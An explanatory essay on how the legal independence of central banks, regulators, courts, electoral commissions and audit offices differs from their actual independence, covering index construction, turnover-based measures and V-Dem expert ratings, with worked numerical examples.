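# The gap between formal and actual independence of public institutions

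## What legal and actual independence mean

Legal independence is the freedom from political control that a constitution, statute or charter grants to a public body. Actual independence is the degree to which that body makes decisions without political interference in practice. Political scientists and economists also call the first "formal" or "de jure" independence and the second "de facto" independence. There is often a gap between the two, and a body can be less or more independent in practice than it is in law. In one country, the law makes the central bank independent, but its governors stay in office for only months. In another, ministers have a legal power to overrule the central bank but never use it.

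Most of the evidence concerns five kinds of body. A central bank issues a country's currency and sets its interest rates. Courts settle disputes under the law, including disputes between citizens and the government. Regulators write and enforce the rules for an industry or activity, as the Food and Drug Administration does in the United States. An electoral commission runs or supervises elections, from registering voters to announcing the result. A national audit office checks the government's accounts. In *Independent Regulatory and Oversight (Fourth-Branch) Institutions*, a guide for constitution drafters, Bulmer (2019) notes that common-law countries usually give this job to a single auditor-general and civil-law countries to a "court of accounts".

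### What counts as independence

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a study of regulators in western Europe, gives the most usable definition. It defines political independence as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians, meaning inducements or threats, and without considering what politicians would prefer. Legal independence is the degree of political independence that the agency's founding documents provide for, and actual independence is the degree it has in practice.

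The second half of that definition is more demanding. If a regulator's chief never hears from the minister but guesses what the minister wants and acts on that, the regulator falls short of actual independence even though nobody has interfered. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, similarly consider an agency independent to the extent that it both forms its own preferences and can act on them without outside constraint.

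Regulated firms, like politicians, have reason to influence a regulator. They have money, expertise and jobs to offer its staff, and economists going back to George Stigler in 1971 have argued that regulators tend to end up serving the firms they regulate, a result they call capture. Gilardi and Maggetti count independence from firms as part of actual independence, whereas Hanretty and Koop set it aside as a separate subject. The choice matters because independence from firms may conflict with independence from politicians. Hanretty and Koop raise the possibility that an agency that depends on its industry gains an ally against ministers, so a captured regulator could look independent of politics. Unless otherwise specified, "independence" below means independence from politicians.

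The scope of a body's powers is separate from its independence. An inspector with a secure ten-year term is independent even if he can only publish advice, while a ministry department that can close a bank on the minister's orders has no independence despite its power. Gilardi's index of legal independence nevertheless includes a regulator's powers to make rules, monitor and punish. Hanretty and Koop leave out the scope of powers, which seems right because a government can widen an agency's powers while tightening its control over the agency.

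### From statute to results

People who argue for independent bodies usually want outcomes such as stable prices or honest elections. Hanretty and Koop point out that this requires provisions in a statute to produce independent conduct, that conduct to produce different decisions, and those decisions to produce better results. The gap between legal and actual independence arises at the first of these steps, when the provisions don't produce independent conduct.

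The later links can fail on their own. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff and was independent both on paper and in practice. Critics still blamed it for regulating too lightly before the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up. Its failure is not evidence of a gap between formal and actual independence, because politicians were not the ones who had distorted its judgment.

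Treating legal independence as actual independence can make independence look ineffective in places that had little of it. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries and compared the scores with inflation. In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Cukierman and colleagues took this as a sign that practice strays further from the law in developing countries. Comparing only laws and inflation could therefore suggest that independence does nothing for poorer countries, when more likely many of their central banks never had much of it.

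### Why governments give up control

It seems odd for a government to create a body that can defy it. The standard explanation is the time-inconsistency problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977 and which helped win them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics. *Time Consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, explains that the problem arises when whoever is in charge later can break an earlier promise and has a reason to.

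Inflation is the usual example, and invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that unemployment settles at 5% whenever inflation turns out as people expected, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point for a while:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The government promises 2% inflation. Employers and unions believe it and agree on modest wage rises. The government then has a reason to break its promise: if it cuts interest rates and lets inflation reach 4%, unemployment drops from 5% to 4%. But employers and unions anticipate this and build 4% into the next wage deal, so 4% inflation no longer creates extra jobs. The government has to raise inflation further to get the same effect, and expectations rise too, until more inflation would do more harm than the jobs are worth, say at 6%. Inflation is now three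 times what the government promised, everyone expects it, and unemployment is back at 5%. If the government suddenly returned to 2% while people still expected 6%, unemployment would rise to 7%.

This problem can arise even when policymakers are neither corrupt nor short-sighted. The Nobel Prize organisation's summary for general readers, *Popular information* (2004), stresses that the result does not depend on policymakers and citizens wanting different things. The same problem exists in taxation, where a government can promise a tax break to attract investment and withdraw it once the factories are built. Kydland and Prescott considered fixed rules as a remedy, but rules that are hard to change limit a government's response to unexpected events. Later economists therefore turned to institutions. If a central bank with a stated inflation goal sets interest rates, politicians who are tempted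 to lower them before an election cannot do so. New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area all adopted versions of this arrangement.

The argument for regulators is much the same. When a government opens a state telephone or electricity monopoly to competition, private investors will stay away if they expect ministers to favour the old state company, and an independent regulator reassures them. Gilardi and Maggetti report that utilities regulators have more legal independence on average than agencies for food safety, medicines or the environment, which is consistent with this argument. They also find two less high-minded motives. A government that expects to lose power may want to keep its successors from changing its policies. Governments also copy each other. As more countries set up independent regulators, others became more likely to do the same, until independence was the default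 and needed no special defence. A government that created an independent regulator because other countries had may have little reason of its own to respect that independence.

The commitment explanation fits electoral commissions and audit offices less well, because the concern there is a simpler conflict of interest. As Bulmer observes, a government that runs elections can use state machinery to influence the result, and a government that audited itself would face a similar temptation.

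### Why they might respect it afterwards

A law granting independence does not guarantee it, because whoever passed the law can usually change it or find a way round it. Cukierman and colleagues open their paper with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. They put the cookies in a box, tie string round it and set it on a high shelf, but at each step Toad points out that they can undo what they have just done.

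Hanretty and Koop offer four reasons why a government might not interfere with an independent agency. Politicians may believe that the agency will make better decisions if they leave it alone, because long-term promises become credible and specialists do the work. They may want somebody else to blame for unpopular decisions. They may think it improper to interfere with a body at arm's length from government. Or they may fear the criticism that interference would bring, even if they don't think it improper.

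These reasons do not protect independence equally well. A minister who thinks meddling is wrong will avoid it even in private, but one who wants to shift blame or fears criticism only has to avoid being seen to meddle. Such a minister can quietly steer the regulator's decision and still blame it for a price rise, as long as nobody finds out. Where these are the main motives, I expect open defiance of the law to be rare and discreet influence to be common.

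Where those are the main motives, open defiance of the law should be rare and discreet influence common.

### How law and practice come apart

Cukierman and colleagues note that central bank laws cannot specify how authority is divided between the bank and politicians in every contingency, and that the gaps are filled by tradition at best and power politics at worst. Much of a central bank's independence also depends on factors outside the statute, such as informal understandings with the finance ministry, the quality of the bank's research department, and the personalities of the people in charge.

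Clear provisions can also fail. Hanretty and Koop note that politicians in some countries are used to ignoring legal provisions they find onerous. Bulmer, whose guide is mostly about writing better provisions, concedes that even the best constitutional rules cannot fully protect these bodies without good leadership and supportive norms.

Habit can also make a body more independent in practice than it is in law. According to Hanretty and Koop, the people who draft statutes in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers over an agency for use in an emergency, without intending ministers to use them regularly.

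The last mechanism doesn't require anyone to break a law. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) apply the seesaw effect, an idea Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors had tested in 2008, to central banks. A reform takes one instrument of control away from politicians, but their aims and the underlying balance of political power stay the same, so they use another instrument. A government that can no longer set the interest rate can still choose who does, and may get much the same rate as before by picking a loyal governor. Ioannidou and colleagues add that laws are difficult to reverse, which gives politicians a reason to work around a reform they cannot repeal. Making a guarantee harder to repeal may therefore lead politicians to apply pressure in other ways without reducing it.

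### A gap in each direction

Turkey's central bank is legally independent, but in practice President Erdoğan's feud with it over interest rates led to a rapid turnover of governors. According to Ioannidou and colleagues, Murat Uysal held the post for sixteen months, until November 2020, and his successor, Naci Ağbal, for a little over four. A governor who has watched this happen to two predecessors knows that an unwelcome rate decision may end their own term early.

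Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia, is the reverse case. Section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 let the government overrule the bank's board when the two could not agree, which is a serious weakness on paper. But when Australia's Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2024) examined a bill to abolish this power for monetary policy, it recorded that no government had ever used it. The news agency AAP's *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay* reported that two former governors, Ian Macfarlane and Bernie Fraser, and the former treasurer Peter Costello wanted to keep the power. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024*, in force since March 2025, repealed only the section's first subsection and left the override procedure in place. The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*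 has since described campaigners' calls for the government to use its "little-known powers" against the bank.

The same two patterns appear among regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti compare legal and actual independence from politicians for 16 European agencies and find only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship, with legal independence accounting for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal guarantees but little independence in practice, while Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent than their statutes implied. The sample is small. The two scores are also measured differently, so large gaps between them are more informative than small ones. A regulator that scores 0.5 for legal independence and 0.6 for actual independence is not necessarily more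 independent than its statute implies.

In Australia, Costello told the Senate inquiry that section 11 did not compromise the bank's independence. But Macfarlane, who also wanted to keep the power, told the same inquiry that it "was definitely on people's minds" while he was governor, according to an account by the Citizens Party, a small party that campaigned to keep the override. If so, the bank was less free than the unused power suggests, at least by Hanretty and Koop's definition, under which a board gives up some independence when it weighs what the government would tolerate. Counting overrides would miss this influence, because the total would be zero whether the board ignored section 11 or considered it when setting interest rates.

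## How legal independence is scored

To measure the gap, researchers need to score an institution's independence both in law and in practice. Legal independence is easier to score because statutes are public. Researchers usually build an independence index by reading the laws that govern an institution and giving points for each protection. Economists built these indices for central banks, political scientists built them for courts and regulators, and the World Bank now scores national audit offices in a similar way.

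To build an index of legal independence, a researcher chooses which legal provisions to include, ranks the forms each can take, gives each form a value (usually between 0 and 1), weights the provisions, and adds up the results. For a central bank governor's term of office, for example, Cukierman and colleagues gave 1 for a term of more than eight years, 0.75 for six to eight years, 0.5 for five, 0.25 for four, and 0 for a shorter term or one that the appointer can end at will.

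Terms set in years have a natural order, but most legal provisions don't, so the researcher has to rank the options. Cukierman and colleagues scored the appointment of the governor as 1 if the bank's board chooses, 0.5 if the legislature does, 0.25 if the cabinet does collectively, and 0 if one or two ministers do. This ranking assumes that a governor chosen by the legislature is freer than one chosen by the cabinet, which is a claim about politics that researchers can't test by reading the statute.

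### Two indices for central banks

In 1991 Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published an index that scores 18 central banks on 15 questions. Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024) describe the questions in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*. The eight political questions cover who appoints the governor and the board, whether each serves for more than five years, whether the government takes part in the bank's decisions or must approve them, whether the law makes monetary stability a goal, and whether the law strengthens the bank's position in a dispute with the government. Of the seven economic questions, five are about lending to the government, one asks whether the bank sets its own discount rate (the rate at which it lends to commercial banks), and one asks whether another body supervises commercial banks.

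Each favourable answer earns a bank one point, except that having no supervisory role earns it two, so the maximum is 16. Germany scored 13, while New Zealand and Portugal scored 3. Grilli and his co-authors called any way of combining the answers "unavoidably arbitrary" and simply added up the points.

Cukierman and colleagues published their index a year later, and it became the standard one. It has 16 provisions in four groups:

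| Group | Provisions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Term, appointment, dismissal, holding other government offices | 0.20 |
| Policy | Who sets monetary policy, who wins a dispute with the government, the bank's role in the government's budget | 0.15 |
| Objectives | The priority that the law gives to price stability | 0.15 |
| Lending to the government | Limits on direct loans (0.15), limits on lending through securities (0.10), who sets the terms (0.10), who may borrow (0.05), and four smaller rules (0.025 each) | 0.50 |

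Lending gets half the total because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, which pushes up prices. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights they considered "most plausible". They had condensed the 16 provisions into eight variables, five of which concern lending, so equal weights would have raised lending's share to 62.5%.

For the 1980s, West Germany's central bank had the highest score for legal independence, 0.69, and Poland's had the lowest, 0.10. Industrial and developing countries had nearly the same median score (one group's was 0.33 and the other's 0.34), so their central banks had about the same legal independence.

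Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives item captures how single-mindedly the law tells a bank to pursue price stability, not the bank's general independence from government. A bank can have a strict mandate even if the finance minister can sack its governor. Including the item makes sense for a study of inflation, but it makes the index a less pure measure of independence.

### Central bank law since the 1970s

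Early studies scored each country's law once, or once a decade, and so missed many reforms. For *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, Romelli (2022) collected every change to central bank statutes in 154 countries between 1972 and 2017 and rescored the law each time. His index has 42 provisions in six equally weighted groups, combining the provisions in both older indices with new ones on the bank's finances and its duty to report. He found 2,490 changes to the law, of which only 286 altered the score.

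Most of those 286 reforms increased legal independence. Reforms peaked in 1998, when the European Central Bank took over monetary policy for the euro area, and the average score for objectives more than doubled over the whole period as more countries wrote price stability into law. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, later extended the data to cover 1923 to 2023. He counted 370 reforms in 155 countries and found that the upward trend had continued despite the 2008 financial crisis and the renewed political scrutiny of central banks after the COVID-19 pandemic. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and records whether each reform increased or reduced the bank's independence.

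Some countries have reduced their central banks' legal independence. Vietnam had the largest fall in Romelli's first dataset, from 0.38 to 0.24, after a reform in 1997. Romelli also found that financial crises and the election of nationalistic parties tended to precede reforms that reduced independence. After 2008, the falls in the index came from laws that gave central banks a role in supervising commercial banks. Romelli follows Grilli and his co-authors in lowering a central bank's score for this role. Adrian and colleagues question this rule because supervision affects monetary policy and there are good reasons for one institution to handle both. If they are right, some of the apparent decline after 2008 comes from the scoring rule, and politicians gained little power from it.

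The upward trend should also be interpreted with care, because it reflects changes in statutes. If a president forces out a central bank governor without amending the law, the score does not change.

### Gilardi's index for regulators

*The Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) adapted the Cukierman index to regulators in 17 European countries, in fields ranging from telecoms and electricity to food safety and the environment. About a fifth of the cases score 0 because the country had no independent agency in that field and left regulation to ministries.

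The index has 21 questions in five groups. Six are about the agency's head, six about its board, four about its relations with government and parliament, four about its finances and organisation, and one about whether it shares its powers with another body. Gilardi averages the answers within each group and then averages the five groups. Because the groups count equally, the single question about shared powers makes up 20% of the total score, while the question about dismissing the agency's head makes up about 3%.

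Hanretty and Koop object to this and to several other features of such indices in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. One is how the indices score a statute that contains no rule on dismissal. Cukierman and colleagues assume that nobody can dismiss the governor and give full marks, whereas Gilardi assumes that the government may dismiss the head and gives none. Another is the spacing between scores. Gilardi gives 1 if the head cannot be reappointed, 0.5 if one reappointment is possible and 0 if there is no limit. But a head who has served two terms may be ready to retire. The prospect of a third would then give ministers little extra leverage, and the drop from 0.5 to 0 should be smaller than the drop from 1 to 0.5.

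### Letting the data set the weights

Hanretty and Koop's alternative is a latent trait model, a method that exam boards use. Someone marking a test in a subject they don't know can still learn which questions are good from the pattern of answers. If pupils who do well on the rest of the test nearly always get a question right, and weak pupils nearly always get it wrong, it is a good test of ability. A question that both groups answer equally well doesn't help measure it. Ability is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly, so the examiner infers it from the answers.

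Here the agencies are the pupils, the legal provisions are the questions, and legal independence is the ability. For each agency and provision the model has an underlying score:

underlying score = α + β × θ + random error

θ is the agency's legal independence, and α reflects how readily statutes grant that particular protection. β is the provision's discrimination, or how sharply it separates agencies with strong statutes from those with weak ones. The higher the underlying score, the more protective the answer the model predicts, and the model estimates the cut-off points between answers from the data. Nobody has to assume that moving from a five-year to a six-year term matters as much as moving from four years to five.

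Hanretty and Koop sent Gilardi's questions to 502 regulators around the world and used the replies of 175. They did not mention independence in the survey, to avoid encouraging flattering answers. They also compared the replies of 20 European competition authorities with the statutes, and the two mostly agreed. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the weights based on these replies may not suit agencies in poorer countries.

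Hanretty and Koop dropped four items that did not fit the rest of the scale. One, whether the agency had exclusive powers, was almost unrelated to the rest of its statute. The other three were related to it in the opposite direction from the one expected. Agencies with more duties to report to the legislature tended to have stronger protections elsewhere, as did agencies whose head or board was appointed by the executive. Hanretty and Koop had doubted from the start how the appointment answers were ranked by independence, because a cabinet with a parliamentary majority can control parliament's choice as well as its own, and parties that share out seats on a board may each pick a loyalist. They add that the method of appointment may still matter for actual independence.

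The weights of the remaining items differ widely. Hanretty and Koop report a discrimination of 1.52 for the rule on whether the agency head may hold other public offices, 0.16 for control of the agency's budget, and 0.13 for its source of funding. A given difference in legal independence therefore shifts the underlying score for the offices rule about ten times as far as it shifts the score for either budget rule.

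A statute that bars an agency's head from other public jobs usually protects the agency in other ways too, but who pays for the agency is a poor guide to the rest of the law, probably because funding depends on the industry. A telecoms regulator can charge its licence-holders, while an environment agency has fewer obvious organisations to charge, however protective its statute. Even a reluctant government can easily concede control of the budget to an audit office, perhaps because, as Hanretty and Koop suggest, audit offices are themselves agents of politicians.

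### A worked example

Two hypothetical agencies illustrate how the weights affect the score. Both have statutes that declare them independent and allow the government to dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy. The first, an energy regulator, is funded by industry fees and sets its own budget, but its head may hold another public post and serve a second term. The second, a medicines agency, is funded by a government grant and needs parliament to approve its budget, but its head may not hold another public post and can serve only one term.

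| Provision | Latent trait weight | Energy regulator | Medicines agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head holding other public offices | 1.52 | 0 | 1 |
| Statement of independence in the law | 1.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Reappointment of the head | 1.06 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dismissal of the head | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Control of the budget | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Source of funding | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **0.67** | **0.58** |
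| **Score with latent trait weights** | | **0.48** | **0.87** |

With equal weights, the energy regulator's answers add up to 4 out of 6, or 0.67, and the medicines agency's to 3.5, or 0.58. For the second score, each answer is multiplied by its weight and the total divided by the sum of the weights, 4.54. The energy regulator gets 2.20 ÷ 4.54 = 0.48 and the medicines agency 3.96 ÷ 4.54 = 0.87. The order has reversed, mainly because the two money items make up a third of the score under equal weights and only 6% under the others. (The full model would also re-space the answers, so this is an approximation.)

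Which ranking is better depends on the question. The latent trait score is a good guide to how much independence the legislators meant to grant overall, but a poor guide to where a hostile minister would interfere, because he could cut the medicines agency's grant in the next budget without touching its head's tenure. Hanretty and Koop describe how Steen Gade resigned as head of Denmark's environment agency two years into a centre-right government that he believed wanted to starve the environment of funding. Budget rules can still matter when they have a low discrimination value, which only means that they don't vary with other protections.

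Adrian and colleagues asked senior central bank officials to rate ten legal protections from 0 to 5. Of the 87 who replied, 64 called financial independence "critical", more than for any other item. Adrian and colleagues use these ratings as weights in a new index, which they present as a replacement for researchers' guesses. But the average ratings run only from about 4.1 to 4.7, so weights proportional to them would be almost equal. The sample also leans towards Europe, where 80% of the countries replied, compared with 17% in Africa.

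### How much the scoring choices matter

Overall scores can remain similar when the weights change. Cukierman and colleagues tried equal weights and got scores that were highly correlated with their original ones. Individual banks can still receive odd scores. Adrian and colleagues compare a bank that has no say in monetary policy but cannot lend to the government with one that controls monetary policy and may lend to the government within strict limits. They calculate that, on the relevant items, the first bank scores 0.50 and the second about 0.42.

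Adding up scores also lets one protection make up for the absence of another that it depends on. Under the Cukierman index, a law earns three-quarters of the marks for its provisions on the governor if the bank's board appoints the governor for ten years and the governor may hold no other office, even if the government can dismiss the governor at any time without giving a reason. Adrian and colleagues therefore give a point only when the law contains every protection they consider necessary, including a long term, outside involvement in the appointment and protection against dismissal without cause. By that test, only 25% of the 151 monetary authorities they scored have an independent governor and 17% have an independent board, though 58% can set monetary policy without the executive.

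The indices also disagree with one another. Romelli notes that 40% of the criteria in the Grilli index are missing from the Cukierman one. Portugal and New Zealand both scored 3 out of 16 on the Grilli index, but on the Cukierman index for the 1980s Portugal scored 0.41, well above the median, and New Zealand 0.24, well below it. Researchers also disagree about whether some provisions strengthen or weaken independence. Gilardi gives an agency a lower score if it has to report to the government, while Romelli gives a central bank a higher score for reporting, arguing that disclosure makes it harder for the executive to capture the bank. Adrian and colleagues side with Gilardi, at least for the United States, where Congress imposed reporting duties on the Federal Reserve in the late 1970s to increase congressional influence over it.

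These choices can change the findings of later research. Gilardi found that governments grant regulators more independence as their own risk of losing office rises, up to a point, after which they grant less. When Hanretty and Koop reran his analysis with their measure, the downturn disappeared. Their measure also correlated slightly more strongly with actual independence in the 16 European agencies described earlier (0.34, compared with 0.23 for Gilardi's), but neither correlation is statistically significant.

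Changing the weights in a legal index doesn't help when officials ignore the law. Argentina's law gave the governor of its central bank a four-year term, and its overall score for the 1980s was 0.40, above the median for developing countries. By tradition, though, governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Australia's law made its central bank look less independent than it was, because the government had a power to override the bank that it did not use. An index that Robin Bade and Michael Parkin published in 1988 put the country in its least independent category for policy, partly because the government had the final say. Both statutes were read accurately, but the results were misleading about the banks. Cukierman and colleagues had deliberately left practice out of their legal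 index so they could measure it separately.

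## How actual independence is measured

Nobody keeps a public record of ministers' calls to regulators, so researchers have to infer actual independence from indirect evidence. They look at how long a body's heads stay in office, ask specialists to rate the country, count reports of political pressure, or ask the body's staff.

### How long heads stay in office

Governments usually announce when a head takes office and leaves it. Cukierman and colleagues used those dates in 1992 to study central banks, and other researchers have since applied the method to regulators, public broadcasters and supreme courts. The simplest measure is the turnover rate:

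turnover rate = 1 ÷ average tenure of the body's heads, in years

If an institution's heads last five years on average, its turnover rate is 0.2 changes per year. Argentina's central bank governors lasted about a year on average, so the bank's rate was about 1.

A government that dislikes an agency head's decisions can dismiss the head, refuse a second term, or make the job unpleasant enough that the head resigns. Hanretty and Koop collected the dates in office of 321 heads of 87 western European regulators and found few outright dismissals, because most heads "jump before they are pushed". Far more often, the government chose not to reappoint them. Portugal's government did not reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of the competition authority, after he argued with ministers over his action against former state utilities. The turnover rate includes all these departures, so researchers can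 calculate it without proving why each head left.

The turnover rate also counts departures that have nothing to do with politics. Some heads leave for better jobs, and others were close to retirement when they took the post. The law affects the rate too. If a statute allows a single four-year term and every head completes it, the rate is 0.25, which is above the average of 0.19 for Hanretty and Koop's regulators. Yet Gilardi's legal index gives the maximum score for a ban on second terms.

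Political vulnerability covers only the departures that come soon after a change of government:

political vulnerability = changes of government followed within six months by a new head ÷ all changes of government

Hanretty and Koop count a new government after every election, change of prime minister and change in the governing parties. A head who leaves soon afterwards may have resigned under pressure, stepped aside so that the new ministers could choose a successor, or reached the end of a term that by law ends with the government's. In all three cases, how long the head stays depends on changes of government.

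Governments can wait longer than six months to replace officials, though. Labour returned to power in Britain in 1997 and declined to reappoint several regulators about three years later, including the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers thought he was not reappointed because he had refused inquiries that ministers wanted for political reasons. The vulnerability measure also misses conflicts within one government's time in office. Turkey's central bank lost Uysal and Ağbal when there had been no recent election or change of government, so their departures do not add to its vulnerability score. However, their average tenure of about ten months corresponds to a turnover rate of about 1.2 governors a year.

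Vulnerability scores also do not distinguish a routine replacement from a purge. Greece's financial markets regulator scores 0.2 because only one of five changes of government brought it a new head. That change, in 2004, replaced the entire board, and prosecutors later charged the departing head with negligence.

The six-month limit is a matter of judgment. When Hanretty and Koop extended it to nine and then twelve months, most of their results held, but the relationship between legal and actual independence was no longer statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level.

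### A worked example

Suppose that a rail regulator opens in January 2000 and its heads have six-year terms. Its first four heads and the changes of government are invented:

| Head | In office | Tenure in years | Last change of government before leaving | Time from that change to departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | January 2000 to January 2005 | 5.0 | March 2002 | 34 months |
| Brandt | January 2005 to July 2010 | 5.5 | March 2010 | 4 months |
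| Costa | July 2010 to January 2013 | 2.5 | October 2012 | 3 months |
| Duval | January 2013 to January 2016 | 3.0 | March 2015 | 10 months |

The government also changed in March 2006, early in Brandt's term, which makes five changes in all. The calculation leaves out the current head, whose tenure has not ended.

The four tenures average 4 years, so the turnover rate is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. A new head took office within six months of two of the five changes of government, so political vulnerability is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40.

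Hanretty and Koop combine the two measures into one score. They first standardise each, which means subtracting the average for all the agencies and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the agencies are spread. This puts both measures on the same scale. They then average the two results and subtract that average from one, so that a higher score means more independence. Among their 87 regulators, turnover has an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while vulnerability has an average of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.14. For the rail regulator this gives:

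standardised turnover = (0.25 − 0.19) ÷ 0.12 = 0.50

standardised vulnerability = (0.40 − 0.09) ÷ 0.14 = 2.21

actual independence = 1 − (0.50 + 2.21) ÷ 2 = −0.36

The real agencies' scores average 1 and range from −2.03 to 1.88, so the rail regulator is well below average. But if Brandt left in 2010 because she was ill, the formula would still count her departure. Without it, vulnerability would be 0.20 and the final score 0.36, so one illness would change the score by about 0.7 points, most of a standard deviation. An agency that has been through only a few changes of government can easily get a misleading score.

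Missing dates make this worse. Hanretty and Koop took their dates from press releases and newspaper archives. Where they knew only the year of an appointment, they entered January as the month. A head appointed in November, after an October election, would then appear to have taken office nine months before the election.

The two measures are only weakly related. Their Spearman correlation, which compares how they rank the agencies and would be 1 if the rankings matched exactly, is 0.33. Hanretty and Koop attribute this low figure largely to the many agencies with a vulnerability of zero, some of which have seen few changes of government. Among agencies with a vulnerability above zero, the ordinary correlation is 0.56. Hanretty and Koop average the two measures because errors in one may partly offset errors in the other. That is reasonable, but an agency that has survived one change of government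 still gets the same vulnerability score, zero, as one that has survived ten.

### Independent or obedient

A head who stays for fifteen years may have resisted every minister, or may never have given a minister reason to complain. Both explanations predict the same length of tenure, so tenure data cannot distinguish between them. Researchers call this observational equivalence. Hanretty and Koop have to assume that low turnover always indicates independence, other things being equal, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

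Another method compares departures with the legal term. Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of regulators used the share of heads who left before completing two-thirds of their term. For the rail regulator, two-thirds of a six-year term is four years, so Costa and Duval left early and the share is 50%. The vulnerability measure identified Brandt and Costa instead. The methods agree more closely across real agencies, where Hanretty and Koop report a correlation of 0.67 between Maggetti's measure and their own. They also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between turnover at regulators and turnover of company chief executives in the same countries, so the rate does not simply reflect how often bosses in a country change jobs.

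These checks help to show that high turnover is political, but they do less to show that low turnover doesn't reflect obedience. To examine that, Hanretty and Koop looked at heads who had served at least twelve years, or about three parliamentary terms. Only 26 had, and 18 of these had worked at agencies with a vulnerability of zero, which Hanretty and Koop take as a sign that they were not subservient. For the other eight, Hanretty and Koop considered their biographies. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environment agency for years under a Conservative-led government. Gordon Borrie ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under the Conservatives, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour peer. They also cite Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head of all, who ran Sweden's environment agency and successfully opposed Olof Palme's government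 over a plan to dam a river.

Paulsson's case is the most convincing because it concerns something he did in office. Kampmann's and Borrie's party ties suggest that they disagreed with the government, but not that they acted on the disagreement. The zero scores are even weaker evidence, because a head who did whatever each government wanted could survive every change of government, leaving the agency's vulnerability at zero. A search for very long tenures could also miss obedient heads, since they may serve for an ordinary five or six years.

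Ioannidou and colleagues' index of governors' independence, described under "Appointing allies to legally independent bodies", deals with part of this problem by taking into account why a government chose a governor.

### Asking experts

Specialists on a country can take into account things that dates leave out, such as a court's habit of ruling for the government. The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, which is based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks experts whether the body that runs national elections has "autonomy from government to apply election laws and administrative rules impartially". They choose one of five answers:

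| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The government, the military or another ruling group controls the body |
| 1 | The body has some autonomy, but favours those in power on critical issues that affect the result |
| 2 | The body has some autonomy and shows some bias, and the effect on the result is unclear |
| 3 | The body is nearly always autonomous and impartial, and any influence on it is too small to change the result |
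| 4 | The body is autonomous and applies the rules impartially |

The question covers whatever body runs the elections, including a ministry, so researchers can compare countries with and without a legally independent commission. However, the question combines freedom from the government with impartiality. A commission that favoured the opposition on its own initiative would be autonomous but biased, and would have no obvious place on the scale.

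For courts, V-Dem asks experts how often the high court's decisions in cases that matter to the government "merely reflect government wishes", regardless of the judges' sincere view of the legal record. Answers range from always (0) to never (4). Under the instructions, a court can rule for the government and still be independent if the government's arguments persuaded it. This is close to Hanretty and Koop's definition of actual independence, but it requires experts to judge what the judges really thought. V-Dem asks the same question about lower courts. It also asks how often the government complies with important rulings it disagrees with, in separate questions for the high court and other courts. The section on courts covers research comparing such scores with other evidence.

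V-Dem covers audit offices in much less detail. Its measure of legislative constraints groups them with prosecutors and ombudsmen, and assesses whether such bodies can question and investigate the executive. An audit office could have that ability but rarely use it against the sitting government.

### How V-Dem combines the answers

V-Dem aims for at least five experts on each question for each country and year. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), at least three of the five should normally be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem excludes people with close ties to a party or senior officials. The experts, most of whom are academics, work separately and state how confident they are in each rating.

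A plain average of the experts' ratings could mislead, because experts use the scale differently. Suppose a country's electoral commission stands at 60 on a hidden 0 to 100 scale of autonomy. One expert gives a 3 to any commission above 55, while a stricter colleague gives a 3 only above 70. Both place the commission at 60, but the first scores it 3 and the second 2. If a neighbouring country's commission also stood at 60 but all five of its experts were lenient, it would look more autonomous.

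V-Dem's statistical model estimates where each expert draws these lines, called thresholds, together with each country's hidden score. It is related to the latent trait model that Hanretty and Koop used for statutes, with experts in place of legal provisions.

A low rating can reflect a strict expert or a bad commission, and the model can separate the two only if different experts rate the same cases. Some 600 to 700 experts therefore rate more than one country. V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone who reads the same description has the same facts, so differences in their ratings reflect how they use the scale. Coppedge and colleagues concede that having even this many experts rate more than one country doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing countries. To give the overlapping ratings more influence, they treat consecutive years in which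 no expert changed a rating as a single observation.

The model also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to experts who raise a score when their colleagues lower theirs. This reduces the effect of careless ratings, but it would also reduce the influence of an expert who was right when the others were wrong.

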